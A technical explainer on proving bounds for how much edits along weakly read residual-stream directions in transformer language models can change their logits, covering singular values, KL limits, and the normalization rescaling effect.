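# Bounding how much near-null residual-stream directions can change a language model's output

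## Residual streams, singular values and what a certificate states

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token in its input, the model keeps a vector of d numbers called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, d is 768. Some directions in this space barely influence later computation, because the weight matrices that take the vector as input shrink its component along those directions almost to zero. Changing the vector along such a direction often leaves the model's behavior the same. Proving this for every input is much harder than observing it on a few thousand, because the proof has to account for the effect of the change in every layer between the point where it is made and the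 output.

The picture of the residual stream as a shared channel goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In their description each attention layer and each MLP (multilayer perceptron, two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them) "reads" by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and "writes" by adding its own output back in. Current models usually also normalize before each read, which means rescaling the vector to a standard size. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) gives the resulting update, which in simplified notation is

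new x = x + F(N(x))

Here x is the residual stream, N is the normalization and F is the attention layer or MLP. N and F form one sublayer. A model with N in this position is a pre-normalization transformer.

The lone x on the right-hand side is the skip path. It carries the old vector forward unchanged, so anything added to the stream at one layer is still there at every later layer unless a sublayer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads do this. If an edit adds a small vector to x halfway through the model, every later sublayer receives that vector, along with any changes it caused in the outputs of the sublayers in between.

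After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The products are the logits, one score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the probabilities for the next token.

Only a few kinds of matrix, called read-in matrices, act directly on the normalized stream. In attention, the query and key matrices set how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the value matrix sets what it draws. The MLP has one input matrix, or two (gate and up) in newer designs. The last read-in matrix is the unembedding. Whether a change along some direction matters depends first on what these matrices do to it.

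### Singular values and Lipschitz constants

The 2×2 matrix W with rows (3, 4) and (0.04, −0.03) sends the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to (5, 0), which is five times as long, and the unit vector (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 0.05), which is a twentieth as long. The two input vectors are perpendicular, and so are their images. The stretch factors 5 and 0.05 are the singular values of W. Every matrix decomposes this way, into perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions and a stretch factor for each pair. The largest factor is the operator norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Inspecting W one column at a time would miss the weak direction, because W stretches the unit vectors along the coordinate axes to lengths of about 3 and 4.

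If the input moves by 2 along (0.8, −0.6), the output moves by 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, whatever the input was. The operator norm alone gives a bound of 2 × 5 = 10, which is a hundred times larger, and this difference is the reason to work with particular directions. The read gain of a unit direction v is the length of Wv, where W already has the learned normalization weights multiplied into it. A near-null direction is one whose read gain is small at every downstream read-in matrix. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) calls the strict null space "brittle for learned matrices", so the definition requires the read gain to be small rather than zero.

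Sublayers are not linear, so they need a more general measure, the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects the rules for computing with it. For a linear layer, the constant is the operator norm. When one function feeds another, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the combined function. A sublayer with constant K has a constant of at most 1 + K once its skip path is included.

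Some functions have no such constant over all inputs but do have one on any bounded region. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit, but its absolute value is at most 20 between −10 and 10. Dot-product attention, the standard kind, also behaves this way because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proved statement about a set S of inputs, a unit direction v at a given layer, a largest change c and an output tolerance η. It states that for every input in S and every number a between −c and c, replacing the residual-stream vector x with x + av at that layer changes no logit by more than η. The certificate must also specify the token positions where the replacement happens, because changing one token's vector is a smaller disturbance than changing all of them.

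This covers removal as well as addition, provided the component being removed is small enough. The component of x along v is the dot product v·x, so removing it means setting a = −v·x. The experimenter can't choose the size of a, as they can with an addition. If the component reaches 3 on some input in S, a certificate with c = 2 does not apply to that removal. A removal certificate therefore also needs a proof that the component's absolute value never exceeds c on S. Replacing the component with another value of permitted size, such as its average, can require a change of up to 2c.

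A certificate's usefulness depends heavily on S. In the strongest certificates, S is every token sequence the model accepts. Their proofs usually cover every possible residual vector, including many that no text produces, which makes the proof manageable but the bound looser. A regional certificate restricts S to inputs on which some measurable quantity stays within limits, such as those whose residual vector at the edited layer has length at least 50. Anyone running the model can check this condition during the forward pass, and the guarantee covers only the inputs that meet it.

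Tests on sampled text don't prove a bound, however large the sample. If someone runs a million passages with and without the edit and no logit moves by more than 0.01, that is good evidence about passages like those. But if one passage in 330,000 broke that limit, a sample of a million would still contain no failures about 5% of the time, and a billion passages would contain some 3,000. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, and a person looking for a failure doesn't draw them at random. More sophisticated sampling has the same limitation. CLEVER, which fits an extreme-value distribution to sampled gradients, often comes closer to a network's true local sensitivity than a proved bound does, but Luo and colleagues note that it yields no formal certificate.

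Samples are unreliable evidence that a near-null direction has little effect. Attention scores and gated MLPs multiply one quantity read from the stream by another, so a response that is tiny on ordinary text can grow on a rare input where the other factor is large. Looking only at the unembedding can also mislead. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop almost to zero from about the 755th of 768, yet a handful of neurons in the last layer write almost entirely into those last few directions and change the model's confidence through the final normalization. Someone who wants to delete a direction, or leave it out of an analysis, needs some way to rule out such effects.

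### From logits to behaviour

A change is behaviourally negligible on S, at tolerance η, if it moves every logit by at most η for every input in S. The tolerance is in logits because the model affects the text a reader sees only through them.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. The logit changes by at most η. The logarithm also changes by at most η, because each term in the sum grows or shrinks by a factor of at most e^η. Each log-probability therefore changes by at most 2η, and each probability grows or shrinks by a factor of at most e^(2η).

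The most likely token can lose η while its closest rival gains η. If its lead is greater than 2η, it stays on top.

The usual measure of the distance between the old distribution p and the new one q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over tokens drawn from p. It is at most 2η, since no log-ratio exceeds that. A better bound uses the fact that the log-ratios all lie in an interval of length at most 2η. *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism* (Rogers and Steinke, 2021) gives a short proof, written for data privacy, that the KL divergence is at most r²/8 when the log-ratios lie in an interval of length r. The average of q/p over p is exactly 1, because the probabilities in q sum to 1. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, this average is also at most exp(−KL + r²/8). Hence KL ≤ r²/8, and setting r = 2η gives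 a bound of η²/2.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove the same limit directly for logits, with r as the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. This version is sometimes smaller, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change any probability. *DV-Lens* (2026) proves the crude linear limit of 2η, which is smaller than η²/2 when η exceeds 4, though neither limit is much use for η that large.

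For example, suppose that v has a read gain of 0.025 at the unembedding, that the vector the unembedding receives changes by 2 along v, and, for now, that nothing else in the model responds. The logit vector then moves by a length of 0.05, so no single logit moves by more than η = 0.05. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 4.0, 3.7 and 1.0. The top token has a probability of 55.8%, and its lead of 0.3 is well over 2η = 0.1. In the worst case that η allows for this token, its logit drops to 3.95 while the others rise to 3.75 and 1.05. Its probability falls to 53.4%, but it stays on top. The KL divergence is 0.00124 against a limit of 0.00125, so the bound is nearly tight here. If the second token's logit had started at 3.92, the same shifts would have put it ahead, at 3.97 against 3.95.

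The calculation ignored some information, though. Three shifts of 0.05 have a combined length of 0.087, which the read gain rules out. Luo and colleagues state the margin rule for changes measured by length, and under that rule a lead of √2 × 0.05, about 0.07, is enough.

Conversely, a small KL divergence does not imply small logit changes. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives a two-outcome example in which one outcome's probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, but the gap between the two logits changes by 6.9. Someone who cares about that outcome could miss the change by looking only at the KL divergence.

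Changes in number format give a scale for judging whether η is small in a real model. Wu and Xu ran the same weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, in different formats on 500 questions and recorded the largest logit change on each. This change averaged about 0.03 when they went from 32-bit arithmetic to the 16-bit format FP16, and about 0.26 when they went to the coarser 16-bit format BF16. People routinely deploy models in both formats, so an η of 0.03 is a modest change for a user to accept. The top token's lead had a median of 2.31 and was below about 0.35 on a tenth of the questions. Because each logit can move by at most η, the lead can shrink by at most 2η, so an η of 0.17 would leave the top token unchanged on roughly nine questions in ten.

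The three BF16 setups changed the top token on between 1.2% and 1.8% of the 500 questions. Every change fell in the remaining tenth, among the 39 questions where the lead was under 0.25, and averages over all 500 don't show this concentration. Wu and Xu also found that the total shift in probability (half the sum of the absolute changes) averaged about 7% of the η/2 bound in their theorem, mostly because η is a maximum over 152,064 vocabulary entries while a few tokens hold nearly all the probability.

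All of this applies to a single next token. For a generated text, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If the divergence is at most η²/2 per token, it is at most Tη²/2 over T tokens. This bound requires S to contain every prefix the model might generate, with the edit in force at each step, so a certificate for prompts alone doesn't cover the continuation.

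Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most the square root of half their KL divergence. For example, the event could be that the response contains a particular sentence.

| η | Lead that protects the top token | KL limit per token | KL limit over 1,000 tokens | Largest change in the probability of any event over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
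| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 16 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 5 | no limit |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 500 | no limit |

In the last two rows the formula gives more than 100 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but rules nothing out. *VeriCache* (2026), which concerns lossy compression of a model's stored keys and values, points out that if the expected divergence per step stays above some floor, the total must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, so the growth with T is not just an artefact of the proof. Long outputs therefore need a much smaller η than single tokens. Keeping the total KL divergence over 500 tokens to 0.01 requires an η of about 0.006, roughly a fifth of the average shift that Wu and Xu measured from FP16 rounding.

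## Finding directions that every downstream matrix reads weakly

The kernel of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero. If a direction lay in the kernel of every read-in matrix after the edit, its direct effect would be zero, and most of the work needed for a certificate would be unnecessary. This condition is hard to satisfy because the skip path carries the direction to all of those matrices. In GPT-2 Small, an edit before the first layer is followed by 49 read-in matrices: the query, key, value and MLP input matrices in each of the 12 layers, and the unembedding. An edit after the last layer is followed only by the unembedding.

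### Why exact kernels are rare

The query matrix of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small has 64 rows and 768 columns, so its kernel has at least 704 dimensions, which is most of the residual stream. But stacking the query matrices of a layer's twelve heads gives a square matrix with 768 rows, which has a nonzero kernel only if its determinant is exactly zero. A nonzero kernel is even less likely for the MLP input matrix, which has 3,072 rows. Its 768 columns are linearly dependent only if 2,305 independent equations all hold at once, and nothing in training makes them hold exactly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) plots the 100 smallest singular values of this matrix for every layer of GPT-2 Small, and all twelve matrices have full rank.

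Newer designs contain some matrices with large kernels. In LLaMA 2 70B, whose dimensions Cancedda (2024) lists in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, 64 query heads share 8 key and value heads. The key matrix therefore has 1,024 rows and 8,192 columns, so it maps a subspace of at least 7,168 dimensions to zero. This doesn't help much, because the query matrix in the same layer is square and can read directions that the key matrix ignores.

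Even a small gain is unusual in a tall matrix. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compares trained weights with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of singular values for a large matrix of independent random entries. With n rows and d columns (n at least d), the range runs from 1 − √(d/n) to 1 + √(d/n) times the root-mean-square (RMS) gain over all directions. The lower end is zero for a square matrix and 0.5 for a 3,072×768 matrix, so before training the MLP input matrix reads every direction with at least about half the RMS gain. All 49 matrices of GPT-2 Small together have 114,769 rows. If their entries were random with equal variance, the lower end would be 0.92, so training has to create any direction that all of them read weakly.

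### Two exact exceptions

LayerNorm, the normalization in GPT-2 and Pythia, starts by subtracting the mean of the vector's coordinates. This step turns both (1, 4, 7) and (11, 14, 17) into (−3, 0, 3). Adding the same number to every coordinate moves the vector along the all-ones direction, so a move in that direction doesn't change what any sublayer receives. The certificate for this direction has a tolerance of zero for changes of any size on any input, but it covers only one dimension out of 768.

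Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides by the RMS of the coordinates without subtracting the mean. RMSNorm turns (1, 4, 7) into (0.21, 0.85, 1.49), but adding 10 to each coordinate first changes the result to (0.77, 0.99, 1.20), so the exception doesn't apply to these models.

The other exception, at the output, is a direction that raises all the logits by the same amount, since a common shift doesn't change the softmax's output. A certificate that limits each logit separately would reject this direction, so it makes sense to subtract the common shift first and apply the tolerance to what remains. The architecture doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists, because the unembedding's outputs span only 768 of the 50,257 dimensions of logit space and the all-ones vector generally lies outside that span. Even if one exists, editing the vector along it shifts all the logits equally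 only if the edit leaves the final normalization's divisor unchanged.

Subtracting the common shift in the logits is still useful for directions that shift every logit by nearly the same amount. If a unit step along v raises every logit in GPT-2's vocabulary by between 0.99 and 1.01, the read gain ‖Wv‖ of the unembedding W is about 224, because Euclidean length combines all 50,257 entries. After the subtraction, the gain is at most about 2.2, and no logit moves by more than about 0.02 relative to the average. For the unembedding, the largest entry of the centered Wv in absolute value is therefore worth recording along with its length.

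### Stacking the read-in matrices

Since exact kernels are almost always empty, the practical goal is to find the directions with the smallest gains. The standard procedure takes four steps:

1. Multiply each column of every read-in matrix by the learned normalization weight for that coordinate. Each sublayer has its own weights. In a LayerNorm model, then subtract from each row its own mean, which builds in the all-ones exception. For the unembedding, also subtract from each column its mean, which removes the common shift.
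2. Put all the matrices downstream of the edit on top of each other, giving one tall matrix S with d columns.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of S and take the right singular vectors (the perpendicular input directions) with the smallest singular values.
4. For each such direction v, compute the read gain at every matrix separately.

Stolfo and colleagues prepare their weights in essentially this way, as does Xu (2026) in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The normalization biases cancel because they are the same with and without the edit.

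S is large, but its right singular vectors can be computed without building it. They are the eigenvectors of SᵀS, which is the sum of the Gram matrices WᵀW of the individual matrices and is only 768×768 in GPT-2 Small. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses Gram matrices to compare everything that writes to the residual stream with everything that reads from it. The comparison takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small on a consumer graphics card.

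For a unit direction v, the squared length of Sv is the sum of the squared read gains:

‖Sv‖² = ‖W₁v‖² + ‖W₂v‖² + … + ‖Wₘv‖²

No single read gain can exceed ‖Sv‖, so if the singular value for v is 0.05, all m gains are at most 0.05. The same limit holds for every unit vector in the span of several singular vectors, using the largest of their singular values. Including another matrix in the stack adds a nonnegative term to ‖Sv‖² for every v, so the smallest singular value can't fall. If the new matrix's own smallest singular value is s, the square of the stack's smallest rises by at least s². Edits at earlier layers have more matrices in the stack, so their weakest directions tend to be less weak.

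The procedure minimizes the sum of the squared gains, but a bound may depend mostly on the largest gain. For a unit direction, the square root of this sum is its length after multiplication by S, which is at least the smallest singular value σ and at most √m times the largest gain. Every direction therefore has at least one gain of σ/√m or more. For example, if σ were 0.7 for GPT-2 Small's 49 matrices, the chosen direction would have no gain above 0.7, and no direction would have all its gains below 0.1.

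Multiplying each matrix by a weight before stacking can narrow this range. If the squares of the weights sum to 1, the weighted stack maps a unit vector to one whose squared length is a weighted average of the squared gains, which can't exceed the largest of them. The smallest singular value of the weighted stack is therefore a lower bound on the worst gain of every direction. One can raise the weight of whichever matrix currently has the largest gain, recompute, and repeat until the bound stops rising.

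A simpler reason to reweight is that the unembedding would also otherwise dominate the sum. With entries of similar size, a matrix with 50,257 rows has about eight times the RMS gain of one with 768 rows. Wang puts the matrices on the same scale by dividing each by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a bound, the weights would ideally reflect how much a disturbance at each matrix can affect downstream computation. Whatever the weights, the certificate has to use the original gains from step 4.

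Wang looks for strong directions rather than weak ones. By pooling the scores of all the attention heads, Wang finds a two-dimensional subspace whose deletion removes 82–96% of a model's ability to continue repeated text, in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Strong directions found from weights alone can therefore matter a great deal to behaviour, but weak directions are harder to interpret.

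### An example with three numbers

For example, a residual stream of three numbers might have normalization weights 1, 0.5 and 2. Matrix A has rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0), and matrix B has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2). Multiplying in the normalization weights changes the second row of A to (0, 0.3, 0) and the second row of B to (0, 0, 0.4). The second coordinate is then the weakest, with a gain of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the third. Without the weights, the third would have looked weakest, with a gain of 0.2, compared with 0.6 for the second.

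The exact kernel of A is the third coordinate axis and the exact kernel of B is the second, so no nonzero direction lies in both. The singular values of the stacked matrix are about 2.24, 0.4 and 0.3. The procedure picks (0, 1, 0), which has a gain of 0.3 at A and 0 at B.

The direction (0, 0.8, 0.6) has a gain of 0.24 at both A and B. Its sum of squares is larger, 0.115 against 0.09, but its worst gain is smaller. We can find it by multiplying A by 0.8 and B by 0.6 before stacking them. The second and third coordinates then both have a gain of 0.24 in the weighted stack, which proves that no direction has a worst gain below 0.24. Because these coordinates tie, a numerical routine may return any unit vector in their plane, and only some of those vectors have a gain of 0.24 at both matrices.

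Now add a third matrix C with the single row (0, 0.4, 0.3), normalization weights included.

| Direction | Gain at A | Gain at B | Gain at C | Length after the unweighted stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0.71, −0.71) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Both earlier choices are now poor. The smallest singular value has risen from 0.30 to 0.36, and its direction is in the third row. The direction in the last row has a slightly larger sum of squares, but its worst gain is still 0.24, which is the lowest possible by the earlier argument with two matrices.

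### What trained unembeddings look like

The spectra below come from single matrices or small groups of them. Adding matrices to a stack can't lower its smallest singular value, so these spectra can understate how strongly the full stack reads its weakest direction.

The singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding have the clearest break, a sharp drop near the 755th, and Stolfo and colleagues treat the last 12 directions as an effective null space. In LLaMA 2 7B they use the last 40 of 4,096, about 1%. They also compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the residual stream. The dropout version had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. The size of the weak subspace therefore depends on how the model was trained, and a count from one model is a poor guide to the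 count in another.

LLaMA 2's unembedding matrix has one very large singular value, followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values the "dark" subspace, which is 256 of 5,120 directions in the 13B model. The 5% cutoff is a convention that comes from dividing the spectrum into 20 equal bands, and it sets no particular limit on the gain of the directions inside. It is also based only on the unembedding. When Cancedda projected the query, key, value and MLP input matrices onto the same directions, those matrices varied greatly in how strongly they read them.

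Directions that the unembedding reads weakly can still have a large effect on the model's output. In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very long vector into the first token's residual stream, almost entirely within the dark subspace. Attention heads that have no useful information to retrieve then attend to that token, which is called an attention sink. Cancedda removed weak directions from the stream and measured the loss on 405 prompts. The loss stayed high until the weakest 5% of directions were restored. Keeping that 5% and removing the next-weakest 25% after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74, even though the unembedding reads the removed directions more strongly.

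In another experiment, Cancedda swapped the weak components between different texts at the same position. This left the first token unchanged, because it is the same in every text, and the sharp dependence on the last 5% disappeared. Most of the damage had therefore come from the first token position, so a certificate that excludes the first token might be much easier to obtain than one that includes it.

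Changes in the dark subspace can still affect a model's predictions after the last layer, where the unembedding is the only matrix left. Xu tested this in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models by replacing the component in the bottom 5% of directions with its average, on 1,024 passages of web text. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, as expected from the singular values, but the KL divergence and the change in loss were on average several times larger than for random changes.

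Xu's explanation is that Euclidean length counts every token in the vocabulary equally, whereas the softmax gives nearly all the weight to a few. Suppose a model is evenly split between "cup" and "glass", and an edit raises one logit by ε and lowers the other by ε. The KL divergence is about ε²/2. If the same shifts apply to two very unlikely tokens, the divergence is close to zero. According to Xu, the weakest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

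This is compatible with the worst-case KL limit of η²/2, which the "cup" and "glass" edit nearly equals. Xu's result shows that a direction isn't negligible just because its singular value ranks near the bottom. The gain has to be small in absolute terms. Averages are also a poor guide, because a tenth of the passages accounted for most of the extra loss.

### What the matrices inside the layers look like

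Staats and colleagues looked for weak directions in BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. Random initialization is expected to produce singular values near zero in square matrices but not in tall ones, so values below the Marchenko–Pastur range in a tall matrix are a sign of learning. The MLP input matrices have such values in all three models. The corresponding singular vectors overlap unusually strongly with the principal axes of the layer's inputs, with an overlap above 0.5 in one 768-dimensional example from BERT. Singular vectors from the random part of the spectrum overlap much less.

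They then deleted singular values from Pythia's matrices, a tenth of the spectrum at a time, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. For the MLP's input and output matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle. A certificate covers edits to the residual stream, which remove the same direction from all the matrices, whereas this edit removes a different set of directions from each. It is also large, removing about a hundred directions per matrix in every layer at once. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the model doesn't use the directions it reads weakly.

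In the same work, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting its smallest singular values before fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. A list of negligible directions for a base model therefore needs checking again after fine-tuning.

The number of directions that count as near-null depends heavily on the threshold. In *SiNGER*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) wanted to alter the features of a large vision transformer without disturbing its next block. They approximated that block by the product of its two MLP matrices, leaving out the nonlinearity and the attention. In one intermediate layer with 1,024 dimensions, 45 directions had a singular value of 0.05 or less. Counting instead the weakest directions that together hold 0.1% of the total squared singular values gave 251. Because the approximation covers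 only one block and omits its nonlinear parts, neither count guarantees that the full model reads those directions weakly. When they moved inputs along their null directions and ran the real block, its output changed but stayed close to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

### Weakly read coordinates that are far from null

The most direct study of weak reading across several kinds of matrix is *Which the Eye Fears*. It concerns massive activations, a handful of residual-stream coordinates whose values grow to hundreds or thousands while the others stay small. The study measures how weakly each matrix reads coordinate k with an erasure score:

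erasure = 1 / (1 + d × G_kk / tr G)

G is the matrix's Gram matrix. Its diagonal entry G_kk is the squared gain of coordinate k, and its trace divided by d is the mean squared gain over all directions. If ρ is the ratio of coordinate k's gain to the RMS gain, the erasure score is 1/(1 + ρ²), so ρ = √(1/erasure − 1). A score of 0.5 means that ρ = 1, so the matrix reads the coordinate with typical strength.

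The table gives the range of scores for massive coordinates in four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, converted to gains.

| Read-in matrix | Erasure score | Gain as a fraction of the RMS gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.65 to 0.53 |
| Query | 0.63 to 0.66 | 0.77 to 0.72 |
| MLP gate and up | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.83 to 0.72 |
| Key | 0.53 to 0.59 | 0.94 to 0.83 |

The study calls these matrices blind to massive coordinates, and for the value and MLP matrices, almost every massive coordinate does score higher than almost every other coordinate. But even the strongest score, 0.78, means 53% of the typical gain, and reaching 1% would need a score of 0.9999. The converted gains understate what a certificate would have to bound, because each coordinate's score comes from the layer that reads it most weakly, while a certificate has to cover all the layers. They also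 leave out the normalization weights, which could raise or lower them.

The study also defines an approximate null subspace for each matrix and measures how much of a coordinate's squared length lies inside it. For the gate and up matrices of the largest model, this share is 89%, yet the erasure score of 0.59 corresponds to 83% of the RMS gain. These results are compatible because the component outside the subspace has 11% of the squared length but a third of the length, and the matrix can read that component strongly. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* gives a more extreme example, in which a direction combines equal parts of one vector that can't affect the output and one that can. Half of the direction's squared length is inert, but the direction keeps 71% of the active vector's gain.

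The massive coordinates also reach values between 280 and 3,920, depending on the model. Removing one would require a certificate that covers changes of that size, so they are poor candidates for removal even though training has made most of the matrices read them less.

The study's interventions suggest how a model could avoid near-null directions. In one variant of a 1.28-billion-parameter model, training kept every value matrix orthogonal, so each one preserved the length of every vector. Perplexity rose only from 14.21 to 14.24. In a stack that contains such a matrix, no direction can have a gain below the smallest normalization weight applied before that matrix. Unless some of those weights are close to zero, the model has no near-null directions before its last attention layer.

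## Normalization: why a small singular value is not enough

A read gain describes what a matrix does to the vector it receives. In a pre-normalization transformer, that vector is the residual vector divided by its own size. An edit along a near-null direction changes that size, and so changes how strongly the matrix responds to everything else in the stream, even if the read gain is exactly zero.

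### The direct term and the rescaling term

RMSNorm multiplies the residual vector x by √d/‖x‖, so the result has length √d whatever the length of x was. (Implementations also add a small constant ε inside the square root, which matters only for very short vectors.) If W is a read-in matrix with the normalization weights multiplied in, its reading of x is

R(x) = √d · Wx / ‖x‖

An edit δ turns this into √d · W(x + δ) / ‖x + δ‖. Subtracting the old reading and collecting terms gives an exact formula for the response:

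R(x + δ) − R(x) = √d · Wδ / ‖x + δ‖ + (‖x‖ / ‖x + δ‖ − 1) · R(x)

The first part, the direct term, has length √d · |a| · ‖Wv‖ / ‖x + δ‖ for an edit δ = av, so it is proportional to the read gain. The second part, the rescaling term, depends on the old reading and the lengths ‖x‖ and ‖x + δ‖, but not on Wδ. Making the read gain ten times smaller therefore makes the direct term ten times smaller but does not change the rescaling term.

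For example, take d = 2, x = (3, 4) and a matrix with the single row (1, 0), which gives the second coordinate zero weight. The reading is √2 × 3/5 = 0.85. Setting the second coordinate to zero raises the reading by two thirds, to √2 × 3/3 = 1.41, even though the direct term is zero.

Removing the component of x along v causes a rescaling that depends only on s, the component's share of the squared length of x. The remaining vector has 1 − s of the squared length, so normalization scales it up by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). A share of 1% gives an increase of 0.5%, and a share of 50% gives 41%. Adding a component usually lengthens the vector, so normalization shrinks everything else. Flipping a component's sign doesn't change the length, so it causes no rescaling.

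The table compares the two terms at the unembedding for a vector of length 50 with d = 768, a read gain of 0.025, and a token whose logit is 15 above the average.

| Component removed | Share of squared length | Direct term (limit for any logit) | Rescaling of this token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| 25 | 25% | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| 35.4 | 50% | 0.69 | 6.2 |

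The direct term is larger for small components because it grows in proportion to the component, while the rescaling term grows with its square. Here the two terms are equal at a share of just under 1%. With a read gain of 0.0025, they would be equal at under 0.01%, so the rescaling term exceeds the direct term at a smaller share when the direction is read more weakly.

At the unembedding, the rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but not the order of the tokens. If two tokens share nearly all the probability and the first token's logit is higher by 2, that token has a probability of 88%. Multiplying the logits by 1.41 raises this to 94%. (LayerNorm's learned bias adds a fixed, unscaled amount to each logit, so the order can change slightly in models that have one.) A certificate that only has to guarantee the top token stays the same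 can therefore often leave out the rescaling at this step. Earlier in the model, the rescaling has to be included, because rescaled inputs to an attention layer or MLP can change its output in any direction.

People who study model internals often hold the divisor at its old value, which they call freezing the normalization. This keeps the direct term, √d · Wδ / ‖x‖, and drops the rest. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual vector and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with the frozen estimate. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average true change. Some of this may be a shift common to all the logits, which wouldn't affect the probabilities. Still, the error was this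 large for ordinary head outputs, which probably have fairly large direct terms, unlike near-null directions.

### Subtracting the mean

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. This step is linear, so the formula still holds if x and δ are both centered first, with R standing for the reading without the bias. The share s must also be computed from the centered vector, which can make a large difference.

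Take x = (14, 10, 9) and v = (1, 0, −1)/√2. The component of x along v has a squared length of 12.5. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 11, which leaves (3, −1, −2), with a squared length of 14. The component accounts for 89% of that, so removing it makes LayerNorm scale up the rest by a factor of about 3.1. Without centering, the component would account for only 3.3% of the squared length of x, 377, and the predicted factor would be 1.017. If the residual vectors of a LayerNorm model have a large offset common to all coordinates, shares computed without centering will greatly understate this rescaling.

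### The Lipschitz constant of normalization

The response to very small edits comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. With ε added to the mean of the squares, as is usual, the Jacobian of RMSNorm is

J = diag(γ) · (I − xxᵀ / (‖x‖² + dε)) / √(‖x‖²/d + ε)

where γ is the vector of learned normalization weights. For LayerNorm, x becomes the centered vector, and the centering matrix multiplies J on the right. The bracket leaves changes perpendicular to x alone and shrinks changes parallel to x almost to nothing, since making a vector longer or shorter hardly affects its normalized version.

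The bracket also includes the rescaling term, which subtracts a multiple of x from v, and W may read x strongly. If v is perpendicular to x, the subtracted term is zero and the first-order response is just the read gain over the divisor. The worst case occurs when v and the direction W reads most strongly each account for half of x's squared length. A small change along v then moves the reading half as much as W's operator norm allows for a change of that length, even if the read gain of v is zero. The singular values of W alone therefore can't give a useful limit on the sensitivity to v, and the certificate must also limit the share of x's squared length that lies along v.

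The operator norm of J is at most max|γ| / √(‖x‖²/d + ε), which is largest when x is zero. The global Lipschitz constant is therefore max|γ|/√ε, which is 316 times the largest weight for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 times for ε = 10⁻⁶. RMSNorm attains this value at x = 0, so the constant cannot be lowered without restricting the inputs. LayerNorm's constant can be slightly smaller because of the centering.

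Published constants look quite different from this one, mostly because of where ε is added. Qi, Wang and Zhang give √d · max|γ|/√ε for both kinds of normalization in *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023). With d = 768 and ε = 10⁻⁵, that is about 8,800 times max|γ|. They add ε to the sum of the squares instead of the mean, so their ε corresponds to d times the usual one. Substituting 768 × 10⁻⁵ for ε in their formula gives 316 times max|γ| again. They also point out that Kim and colleagues measured changes by the largest coordinate in an earlier derivation, so that constant isn't directly comparable.

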